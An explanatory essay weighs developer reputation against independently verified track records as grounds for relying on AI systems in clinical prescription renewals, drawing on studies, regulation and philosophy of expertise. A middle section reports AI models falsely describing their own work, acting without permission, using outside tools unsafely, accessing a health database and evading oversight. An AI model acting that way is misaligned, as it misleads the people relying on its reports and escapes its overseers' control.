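# Developer reputation or verified track record: what deference to AI systems should rest on

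## What deferring to an AI system means

Deferring to an AI system means believing its answer, or acting on it, because of where the answer came from and without checking it independently. People have long deferred in this way to doctors, accountants and pocket calculators, and many now defer to AI systems too. People disagree about how to decide which AI systems deserve this deference.

Suppose a clinic is choosing between two AI systems to handle renewals of blood-pressure prescriptions for adults. One is a famous laboratory's general assistant, built on a very large model that tops the public rankings, but nobody has published a count of how often it gets renewals right. The other comes from a small firm that none of the doctors had heard of. Clinicians with no tie to the firm have checked 200 of its tool's decisions on this kind of renewal, and the clinic can read the results. The clinic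 has neither the staff to recheck every renewal nor the expertise to examine how either product works. It has to pick one and decide how far to act on its recommendations.

Doctors already face something close to this choice. They can use OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers clinical questions, or the general models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which product had written them, and they preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy. OpenEvidence ran that survey. An earlier study from NYU Langone had favoured the general models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence called for the NYU study's retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and that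 the lead researcher stood by the work. So a doctor choosing between the tools also has to judge the evaluators.

### Deferring, taking a suggestion and checking

A doctor defers to the clinic's tool when she signs a 90-day renewal because the tool recommended it. If she instead opens the patient's chart, looks up the latest blood-pressure readings and kidney tests, and decides from those, she is checking the recommendation, after which she has little reason to care who made the tool. She may also treat the recommendation as a suggestion and weigh it with what she remembers of the patient. In practice, a clinic can both check and defer. If it rechecks one renewal in twenty, it still defers on the other nineteen, though with better information than a clinic that rechecks none.

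*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference on hard problems as relying on another entity because one perceives it as more capable than oneself. That perception can be wrong. A person can defer and still be open to doubt. *Caveat Usor*, a philosophical paper on trust in AI, treats trust as an attitude of not questioning a source, and pairs it with vigilance, a readiness to suspend that attitude when signs of malfunction appear. Vigilance is weaker than checking, since the vigilant user does not look for those signs. Philosophers also disagree about whether an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons or only be added to them, a central question in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025).

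Writers on AI safety sometimes use "deferring" to mean something much larger. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses it to mean leaving to AI systems virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The clinic only has to decide whether to act on particular answers to a known kind of question.

Where checking is easy, the source of an answer hardly matters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates when its cycle will end. Its owner is misled for a week or so, then learns to allow for the error. Mistakes in prescription renewals are harder to notice. A patient usually cannot tell whether a dose still suits her, and although her doctor can, checking takes up the time the clinic bought the tool to save, and for some drugs it requires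 finding recent blood tests. Other mistakes come to light only months later. An overseer, a person or AI model assigned to check what a system produces, may run into the same limits. People may also stop checking when they still could. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which participants with access to AI checked facts less and did worse.

Since January 2026, Utah has let a company called Doctronic renew some prescriptions by AI, in a pilot scheme designed to move gradually from checking the system to deferring to it. Under the design described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. From then on, the system works alone and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require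 one. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

### What a user can go by

Developer reputation is what people generally believe about the organisation that built a system. In the clinic's case it includes the laboratory's fame, its earlier products and perhaps the thought that a large company has more to lose from a scandal.

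Model scale is the size of a model, which developers usually measure in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models generally cost more to run. In the tests reported in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the most expensive model cost about 500 times as much to run as the smallest model in the MedGemma medical family. The larger models often did better, although MedGemma beat some much larger general models on medical images. Buyers can seldom find out a model's size. *Promises and challenges of applying large language models in the healthcare domain* lists the sizes of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the first Gemini models as undisclosed, so a belief that a product is very large often rests on the developer's name.

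A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which evaluators score and rank systems. A system's score is the share of tasks it got right, or of the available marks it earned. How well the score predicts performance in the clinic depends on how closely the test cases resemble real ones, and Feng and colleagues object that medical benchmarks have relied largely on hypothetical questions. A rank is less informative than a score because it omits the size of the gaps between systems. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues ran 150 invented consultations in Polish for *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026). Doctorina, a clinical product, came first, with the reference diagnosis at the top of its list in 82.0% of cases, and Kimi K3, a general model, came second with 78.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true gaps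 that the data leave plausible, ran from 4 points in Kimi's favour to 10 in Doctorina's, so a buyer could not be sure from this evidence which was better.

Doctorina also shows how a system differs from the model inside it. An AI system consists of a model and its instructions, tools, data sources and settings, and users interact with all of these together. Doctorina adds to its language models task-specific instructions, separate components for clinical reasoning and for talking to the patient, and software that keeps track of the consultation. Nkansah and colleagues, most of whom work for what appears to be the product's developer, tested the whole product, so their comparison cannot separate the models' contribution from that of the other components. A product may therefore perform better or worse than its model's benchmark score suggests.

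Systems also change. A version is one fixed state of an AI system. Changing the model, instructions or tools creates a new version even if the name on the screen stays the same, and users may be unable to tell. OpenEvidence had no version number that Feng and colleagues could cite, so they identified the version they tested by its date, 15 June 2026. Repeated runs can differ too. When Nkansah and colleagues put the same 150 cases through Doctorina twice, the two runs were both right or both wrong about the leading diagnosis in only 128 cases.

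The small firm offers the clinic a different kind of evidence, a verified track record. This is a history of a system's results in one domain, scored against ground truth by someone independent of the developer.

A domain is a defined kind of task and population. Utah set a narrow one for Doctronic's system, which may renew medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle prescriptions for controlled substances. Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which someone is an authority only for a particular person, in a particular domain and at a particular time. On that view, a system might be an authority on renewals for a patient but not for a cardiologist, and it might lose that authority after an update.

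Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome used to score an answer. In an invented consultation, the designers write it into the case. For a real renewal, it is harder to establish. The standard might be what a second doctor would have decided or how the patient fares over the next six months, and a renewal could meet one standard and fail the other. A comparison of preferences, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, has no fixed standard. It shows which answer physicians thought was more accurate, but the preferred answer can still be wrong.

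Independent verification is the part of a track record most often missing. Doctronic has said publicly that its system agrees with human doctors 97% of the time, but the company compiled that record itself. Nonalgorithmic reported in November 2026 that the state was only then reviewing the figures, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. It also reported that in 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians had disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. Whether 13 is alarming or reassuring depends on the total number of cases used to calculate the error rate. The right total is not obvious, since the AI had completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that patients made between January and September.

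### Well-placed reliance

Whether the clinic goes by the developer's reputation or a verified track record, the aim is to follow the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Researchers usually call this appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies two ways to fall short of it, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

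*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) counts both errors in an experiment in which 240 people, advised by an AI model, judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts who had not seen the model's advice supplied the ground truth, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants could study the photographs and judge for themselves, so they were taking advice more than deferring, but the errors are counted the same way. The figures are shares of all decisions.

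| | Advice was right (75%) | Advice was wrong (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person followed it | 54.2% (well placed) | 15.3% (over-reliance) |
| Person overrode it | 20.8% (under-reliance) | 9.7% (well placed) |

Participants were right in 63.9% of their decisions, but would have been right in 75% if they had followed every piece of advice. When they overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one as to correct a wrong one.

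These people would have made more right decisions if they had followed the AI more often. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* does not treat blanket acceptance of an accurate system as appropriate reliance, because the user is complying without telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment, when Mishra and colleagues displayed the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, people became more willing to agree with the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. They followed right advice more often, in 74.7% of cases against 69.8%, and overrode wrong advice less often, in 35.8% of cases against 41.9%.

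Evidence about a source has the same limit. If the clinic knows that a system is right three times in four, or that a famous laboratory built it, it still does not know which renewals are wrong. Such evidence can help the clinic choose which system to follow and, if the results are detailed enough, for which patients and drugs. Catching the remaining mistakes requires checking individual cases.

How common each error is depends on the task and on how it is counted. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only changes of mind, so over-reliance means dropping a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses a similar count and found that teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from it. In cases where the teams had started out right, wrong advice misled them 1.7% of the time.

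Rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one also differ in the harm they can do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) considers community health workers in India who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training, peers and supervisors, but one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The paper therefore treats over-reliance as the more serious failure. This seems right where ordinary care is nearby, but for a patient with no car and no doctor nearby, a wrongly refused renewal may mean weeks without tablets. *The Decision to Verify* holds that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance.

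### Three answers to the clinic's problem

The clinic could go by reputation, treating the laboratory's name, the model's scale and its benchmark rank as the best available signs of quality, and choose the general assistant. It could go by track record and choose the small firm's tool, because outsiders have checked only that tool's results on this kind of renewal. Or it could weigh name, rank, record and its own doctors' knowledge together, and check individual answers where a mistake would be serious.

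Much of the disagreement between these answers is about facts. The clinic loses little by relying on a developer's name or a system's rank if famous developers' systems and the leaders of the rankings also tend to be the most accurate in narrow domains, but otherwise it learns almost nothing from either. The case for the record depends on how much 200 checked cases can show about the next thousand, and on how soon an update to the tool makes them out of date. It also depends on whether clinics, overseers and regulators would consult such records, given what they rely on now. Producing the records requires collecting cases, establishing the right answers and paying reviewers, and a firm whose sales depend on the result has a motive to favor easy cases.

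## The case for relying on the developer's reputation

Nobody has published a count of how often the famous laboratory's assistant gets renewals right. Defenders of reputation can reply that for many products no such count could exist yet. A clinic considering a system released last week has no track record to check. Testers can get some evidence sooner by running the system on old charts, but they cannot learn that way how doctors and patients will behave when the tool is in use. In the meantime, the clinic can look at how the developer's other products have turned out.

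Products also change while their track records grow. Utah's pilot completed at most about 67 renewals a month, so reviewers who checked every one would have needed three months to reach 200. OpenAI releases models faster than that. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched GPT-6 Astra early in September, added GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. A tool that moved to each new flagship model would have changed before reviewers finished counting the old version's mistakes. It is hard to know how much of the old record would still apply, but the company's staff and testing methods would be largely the same.

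Very rare failures are harder to detect from a track record. If a tool approves a dangerous combination of drugs once in 10,000 renewals, a sample of 200 would most likely contain no such case, and the clinic couldn't distinguish the tool from one that never makes the mistake. The failure might appear in the record only after a patient was harmed. A careful developer can look for it before release by testing the system on invented dangerous cases, so the clinic has reason to care whether the developer does this testing.

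A company's security and safety habits affect everything it ships. Insecure servers put patients' data at risk in every product that runs on them. If managers are willing to hold back a profitable product that fails a safety test, customers of all the company's products benefit. The clinic can therefore learn something about the renewals assistant from evidence about the company, even if that evidence came from a coding tool.

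### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. At times it used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but had not met the company's standard for either honesty or asking permission, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

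A record of right and wrong answers could easily miss faults in how an AI system did its work. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) points out that the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out steps on a computer, needs to know whether the agent stayed within its task and whether its account of its work is reliable. For example, an assistant might recommend the right dose but falsely report that it checked the patient's kidney tests. Reviewers who score only the dose will mark the case correct. The doctor, trusting the report, may not check the tests for the next patient either.

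An older version's record would not have helped either. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on these points than GPT-6 Astra, so a clinic that had watched GPT-6 Astra behave well for a month would have been wrong to expect the same of the update. OpenAI found the change in its own tests before any customer could.

The episode is evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a planned launch of its most capable model, but it is hard to say how strong that evidence is. Outsiders know about the faults only from OpenAI's own account of internal tests, and they do not know how many models with similar faults passed. As with the 13 disputed renewals in Utah, they have no total to compare the one shelved model with. Zeff calls it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety, which could mean that such faults are rare or that developers usually release models despite them.

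OpenAI's reputation also includes less flattering events. The Milwaukee Sun reported that one of its experimental systems had accessed Australia's health system database, and that the company had warned that GPT-6 Astra could at times evade human oversight. IANS notes that the reports did not tie the shelved model to OpenAI's earlier security incidents, and that OpenAI had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development to test additional safeguards. A clinic relying on reputation would have to weigh all of this without an agreed method.

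### Why a firm protects its name

Economists have an explanation for why a company might hold back a bad product even if its managers are not conscientious. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) imagine firms that care only about money, in a market where no court enforces promises. Each firm can make a product to a high standard or, more cheaply, to a minimum standard. Before buying, customers can tell only whether a product falls below the minimum. If a firm sells the cheap version at the high price, every customer finds out by the next period and stops buying from it.

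Klein and Leffler show that this threat alone does not keep the firms honest. Competition pushes the price of the good version down to what it costs to make. An honest firm then has no future profit to lose, and a firm that cheats once comes out ahead. Customers expect the cheating, so they refuse to pay for anything above minimum quality. As a result, nobody sells the good version, although customers want it and firms could make it.

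A higher price can solve this problem. If customers pay more than the high-quality version costs to produce, an honest firm earns extra profit every year, and it stays honest as long as that future profit is worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra payment to "protection money". They say the payment matters most for goods where quantity cannot make up for quality, such as drugs. Medical advice seems to be another example, since two unreliable opinions on a dose are a poor substitute for one good one.

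The high price attracts rivals, but they cannot win customers by charging less, because customers take a low price as a sign of low quality. Instead they compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. This spending works like collateral, which the firm forfeits if it cheats. On this account the clinic has a reason to give weight to a famous name, since a firm that has spent heavily on its name has more to lose.

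Suppose an AI developer's good reputation brings in an extra $10 million of profit a year. At a discount rate of 10%, which means that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today, that income is worth $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million if it continues indefinitely. Suppose also that the developer could save $20 million by skipping safety tests, but would lose the whole $100 million if customers found out. If *p* is the chance that they find out, the expected loss is *p* × $100 million, which exceeds the $20 million saved only when *p* is above 20%. The developer therefore has a financial incentive to run the tests if the chance of exposure is 50%, when the expected loss is $50 million, but not if it is 10%, when the expected loss is $10 million.

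That threshold depends on how much the firm would lose and when. Klein and Leffler note that a firm with growing sales needs a smaller premium to stay honest, while forgetful or poorly informed customers make cheating more profitable. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the saving at $20 million.

| Assumption | What exposure would cost, in today's money | Chance of exposure above which testing pays |
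|---|---|---|
| As above | $100 million | 20% |
| The extra profit grows by 5% a year | $200 million | 10% |
| Exposure comes only after five years | $62 million | 32% |
| Half the customers stay | $50 million | 40% |

The row on growth favours large, fast-growing AI companies, as does Klein and Leffler's observation that people who buy from a big firm are more likely to have friends and relatives who buy from it too, and so hear about its failures sooner. The clinic's situation is closer to delayed exposure, since a patient who has a stroke months after a wrong renewal may never connect it with her tablets. The model leaves out lawsuits, fines and the managers' own consciences, which would all further discourage skipping tests.

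If nobody could ever discover the failures, *p* would be zero and no reputation would be valuable enough to justify the cost of testing. The incentive to test is therefore strong for faults that users can see, such as an agent sending an email nobody asked for, but weak for errors that are hard to notice, such as a slightly wrong dose, which is where the clinic most needs help. A clinic that relies on the developer's reputation is also relying on other people to find the faults, such as doctors who review answers, academics who run tests, journalists and regulators.

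Defenders of reputation can point out that the checking it depends on may cost less than keeping a full record, since one well-documented scandal may be enough to damage a company's name. The threat of scandal can therefore work in domains where nobody has the money to count every mistake. But the threat is imprecise. Customers learn from a scandal that something went wrong, and the firm has little reason to fear that a modest rise in ordinary errors will cause one.

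The mechanism also fails for a firm that expects to close. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, it will cheat in its last period, customers will refuse to pay extra then, and the same reasoning applies to the period before. If the date is uncertain, the threat can still work. A start-up that is running out of money may therefore care less about its reputation than an established laboratory does. Customers must also know whom to blame. If a clinical product combines one company's software with another's model, a doctor may not know which company to stop trusting when the product fails.

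### A regulator's trial of trusting organisations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent five years testing whether it could rely partly on its assessment of a company instead of reviewing each product in full. The FDA regulates some medical software as medical devices, under rules that date from 1976, and it considered those rules a poor fit for products that companies update often. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. Under the proposed scheme, the FDA would first appraise a company, then decide whether a particular product needed a review before going on sale. If it did, the FDA would carry out a shortened review. The company would monitor the product's performance once it was on sale.

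*The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA's final report on the scheme, starts from the premise that a company that consistently applies rigorous development and maintenance methods produces safe and effective software. Many of those methods are the same across a company's products, so examining them again for every device wastes effort. This is the argument from shared habits, though the FDA could inspect those habits directly.

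The FDA included only nine companies because federal rules require an agency to get special approval before asking ten or more respondents identical questions. Its examination of each company, which it called an "excellence appraisal", had twelve elements. These covered the company's leadership, staff and openness, its management of patient safety risks and outside suppliers, and every stage of its software work from setting requirements to maintaining the finished product.

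To measure these qualities, the FDA collected 250 indicators and metrics from the companies, a public workshop, public comments and published research. It sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). The early appraisals took three or four days at a company's offices, where staff explained what they did. Later the FDA asked companies to send evidence and indicators in advance, partly because of COVID-19. It decided that remote appraisals were workable, although visits went into considerably more depth (FDA, *Developing the Software Precertification Program*, 2020, and the final report). Appraisers learned more from indicators of how well a process worked over time than from the company's written procedures.

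An appraisal of this kind is much better evidence than fame, because the FDA's appraisers could ask how many defects a company had found and how quickly it fixed them, while the clinic knows only the laboratory's name. But the FDA did not publish its findings on individual companies, since some of the information was commercially confidential, so a hospital could not have used them to choose a supplier.

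The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of an ordinary review. In May 2019, staff combined randomly chosen past submissions from different product areas with a mock appraisal summary. Mulero (2019) reports in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* that the team based the summary on public comments and its visits to the nine companies. The FDA said the results supported the feasibility of a shorter review.

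Because the summary was a mock-up, the exercise could show whether reviewers could work with such a document, but not whether companies with better appraisals made safer products. The FDA later compared ordinary reviews with shortened ones that left out some of the software documents, and reported that the information reviewers needed from the missing documents varied. Documents showing how a product's clinical evaluation and performance matched its intended use remained essential. The FDA also found that reviewers could use either a bare statement that a company had passed or a detailed report of its appraisal, but that a summary of medium length raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, remarks that a detailed report might burden companies as much as the documents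 it was meant to replace.

The pilot then tried the approach on new products. The first one submitted was Somryst, Pear Therapeutics' software for treating chronic insomnia. Products at this stage still went through a full ordinary review, and the shortened review served only as a comparison, so nobody ever relied on an appraisal to put a device on sale.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that, for moderate-risk devices in general, appraising the company could not replace reviewing the product's own clinical performance and cybersecurity. It found these reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the FDA said it needed to do more work before it could tell which ones it might safely let through based on the company's appraisal, because medical uses and technologies varied so widely. A company may have excellent procedures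 for finding software defects and still build a tool that incorrectly identifies which patients need a new blood test, an error that would be found by examining the tool's clinical results.

The pilot was too small and too constrained to settle how far a regulator can rely on trust in a company. Under existing law, the FDA could formally apply the new approach only through its De Novo route, which is meant for new kinds of device with no equivalent on the market. Few of the nine companies' products qualified. Any special requirements the FDA set for one of those products would also have bound competitors that later sold equivalent devices, including companies outside the pilot. The FDA could not compel participants to provide extra information, and although they volunteered a good deal, it came in forms that were hard to compare. The FDA also began the appraisals without fixed criteria, and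 the results were too vague to guide regulatory decisions. The scheme might have done better with clearer criteria and the legal powers it needed.

The FDA concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a scheme. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, quotes Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had warned the agency for years about its legal powers and thought it had wasted time and money. The FDA still suggested that appraising companies could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the remaining ones concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal cannot reveal. That would give trust in the developer a substantial role, but the clinic would still need evidence on the product to judge whether renewals are accurate.

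Al-Faruque also raises a problem of fairness. A new company has little history to show an appraiser, so an established competitor starts with an advantage. Defenders of reputation began by observing that new systems have no record, but their approach has the same problem when the company itself is new. Relying on the developer's reputation helps a famous laboratory with its first medical product but does nothing for a small firm without one, however good its tool is. If everyone chose this way, the small firm might never get enough users to build one.

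### Credit from one domain to another

Critics object that a laboratory's fame for coding tools or mathematics is no reason to trust it with blood-pressure tablets. The FDA's experience partly supports them, since even a close examination of a company could not replace clinical evidence about its device.

Part of a reputation does carry over. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers who catch a firm cheating stop buying any of its products whose quality they cannot judge in advance. A scandal over renewals could thus cost the laboratory sales of its coding tools, which gives it a stronger motive to be careful in medicine than a firm with nothing else to sell would have. But the model assumes that every firm has the same technology and only has to decide whether to use it well. However careful its reputation makes it, a laboratory may still lack the clinical data or the experience with patients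 that the task requires.

Defenders reply that in AI, ability carries over too. A general model answers questions on medicine and tax with the same trained network, so improvements in reading, reasoning and following instructions can help with both, whereas a surgeon's skill is little evidence of how good their tax advice would be. If capabilities tend to rise together, a laboratory that leads in several fields probably does well in others that nobody has tested, and the clinic is right to count the laboratory's success elsewhere in its favour. Only measurement can show how strong this tendency is and whether it extends to tasks as narrow as renewals.

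GPT-6.1 Astra was OpenAI's most capable model at completing long tasks, but it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions and reporting its work truthfully. A clinic could therefore accept that capabilities rise together and still be unsure whether the latest model would ask before acting. The defenders' reply is most useful when the clinic has to choose between two products that nobody has tested on renewals, but the small firm's tool has been checked on 200 decisions.

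## The case for relying on a verified record in the domain

The small firm's 200 checked renewals are results on the task the clinic wants done. Philosophers had reason to value this kind of evidence long before AI systems gave advice, because people have always had to choose between human experts whose work they could not judge.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and has no knowledge of the subject that she trusts to settle the question. Goldman finds the same puzzle in Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Bell points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) that someone choosing between two AI systems faces almost the same problem.

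For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions in it. Someone can have a reputation as an expert without either. To tell the difference, a layperson can look at five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, other experts' appraisals of their competence (including degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their past records.

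Arguments are of limited help to a layperson, who usually cannot tell whether the premises are true. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first knows more. But he warns that a skilled debater can sound better informed than a real expert. This evidence is weaker still for language models, which can write wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

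Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a source endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, so a listener who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. A second source that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second source merely repeats the first, it agrees even when the first is wrong, so the listener should stay at 80%. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing. Similarly, a clinic should be cautious when two medical AI products agree, since both may run on the same underlying model.

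Appraisals by other experts are only as reliable as those experts' judgement. A laboratory's standing among specialists who have tested its products is one such appraisal. It is stronger evidence than the laboratory's public fame, because many of the laboratory's admirers may be repeating one another.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. The clinic therefore has good reason to discount a developer's tests of its own product and to ask who paid the reviewers of a competitor's.

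Goldman thinks that past records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence", because a novice who cannot judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. In 2001, only people with the right training could work out whether there would be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that the astronomer has special knowledge without learning any astronomy. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether a repair worked. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine among thousands that cures the patient.

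Renewals of blood-pressure prescriptions are harder to check than eclipse predictions. Anyone can see whether a patient has a stroke, but that does not settle whether the renewal was right, because some well-treated patients have strokes and many badly treated ones do not. The small firm's record therefore depends on the judgement of the clinicians who reviewed it, so a patient who relies on the record is also trusting those clinicians.

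Goldman allows that once laypeople have verified a few experts directly, they can give some credit to others whom those experts have trained or recommended. The laboratory's defenders could make a similar argument for a new model from a team whose earlier models did well. But the credit has to start with somebody's checked results in the domain, and the laboratory has none on renewals. Goldman also concedes that laypeople can rarely look up a record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses.

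### Relying on a process that nobody can follow

A clinic can ask a doctor to explain her decision and judge the explanation, but nobody can yet trace in useful terms how a large neural network reached its answer. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that people need to inspect the inner workings of such a system before they have good reason to believe it.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject that conclusion for computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a person to check. They build on Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If it made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. Durán and Formanek's version, computational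 reliabilism, holds that scientists can justifiably believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

They then need a way to tell which simulations are reliable, and they propose four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation tests whether its results match measurements of the real world.
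- **Robustness.** Researchers build different models of the same thing and see whether the results agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would fall ill.
- **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers know which techniques have worked before and which have failed.
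- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the assumptions are sound and the results plausible.

A verified track record is closest to validation. The history of successes and failures mostly concerns methods, such as ways of designing a network, and a particular simulation can use a proven method badly. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, but they accept that people must rely on it more where data are scarce, as in climate science. This supports the case for reputation when a system is brand new. Durán and Formanek also require reasons for trusting the checks. The clinic would need a reason to think the reviewers of the 200 renewals were competent, and then perhaps a reason to trust whoever said so. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

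Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He treats reliability as a tendency to give right answers across a suitable range of cases, so a record is evidence of reliability, not the same thing. To show how a high score can mislead, he uses a 2016 study in which two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that this still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, not on facial features such as mouth shape.

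Durán uses the example to show that accuracy is not enough for reliability. It also shows that a record is only as good as its ground truth. Wu and Zhang scored their network on whether the police wanted a person or a court had convicted them, then treated the result as a discovery about criminal faces. Similarly, if reviewers counted a renewal as correct whenever it matched the previous doctor's prescription, a renewals tool that copied every old mistake would get a perfect score.

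Durán also discusses Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. A hospital in Seoul would have learned little from the American results, so the definition of a domain has to include the patients as well as the task.

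### Duede's objection

Computational reliabilism treats past success as one kind of evidence among several. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks whether past success could be enough without the others, and answers that for deep learning models, the large neural networks behind most current AI, it could not. He first sets aside the success of deep learning in general. Nobody has counted all the failed attempts to train a model, and the field's overall record would reveal little about any particular one. His argument about a particular model runs roughly as follows:

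1. Developers test a model on examples that they kept out of its training. A good score is evidence about new cases only if those cases resemble the test examples.
2. Training can produce many models with equally good scores that behave very differently once people use them.
3. In many fields, unusual cases are common when taken together, and there are so many kinds that no test can include them all.
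4. To find out which models will cope with unusual cases, scientists would need to know what general rules each model follows, and they cannot yet read such rules from the network.
5. Scientists who know only that a model has done well therefore do not know when it will fail, so its past success does not by itself justify relying on it.

Suppose two renewal tools each get 97 of 100 test charts right. One has learned to use kidney function, while the other uses age, because most patients with poor kidney function in the training data were old. The second tool is dangerous for a 30-year-old with kidney disease, but nobody would learn this from the test if its charts included no such patient.

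Duede thinks scientists can have good reasons to trust deep learning. He expects some of these reasons to come from experiments on the models themselves, though he considers the current methods immature.

The best reply is that a verified track record can be much better evidence than the test scores in Duede's first step. If reviewers take their cases from actual use, unusual patients turn up about as often as in the clinic. The tool that relies on age would make mistakes that the other did not, and with enough cases their records would differ. Duede's second step is that models with equal scores can behave differently in use, and a record from use is the way to find that out.

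The fourth step also seems too demanding. Duede himself points out that scientists relied on mercury thermometers because the readings matched temperature closely, and that seventeenth-century astronomers used telescopes without understanding how the lenses magnified. He answers that a thermometer is physically connected to the temperature through mercury, which always expands in the same way, whereas a deep learning model is a mathematical function with no such connection to the world. This difference is real, but the early users did not know the physics either. They tested their instruments to find out where they worked, and the clinic can do the same with one version of a tool.

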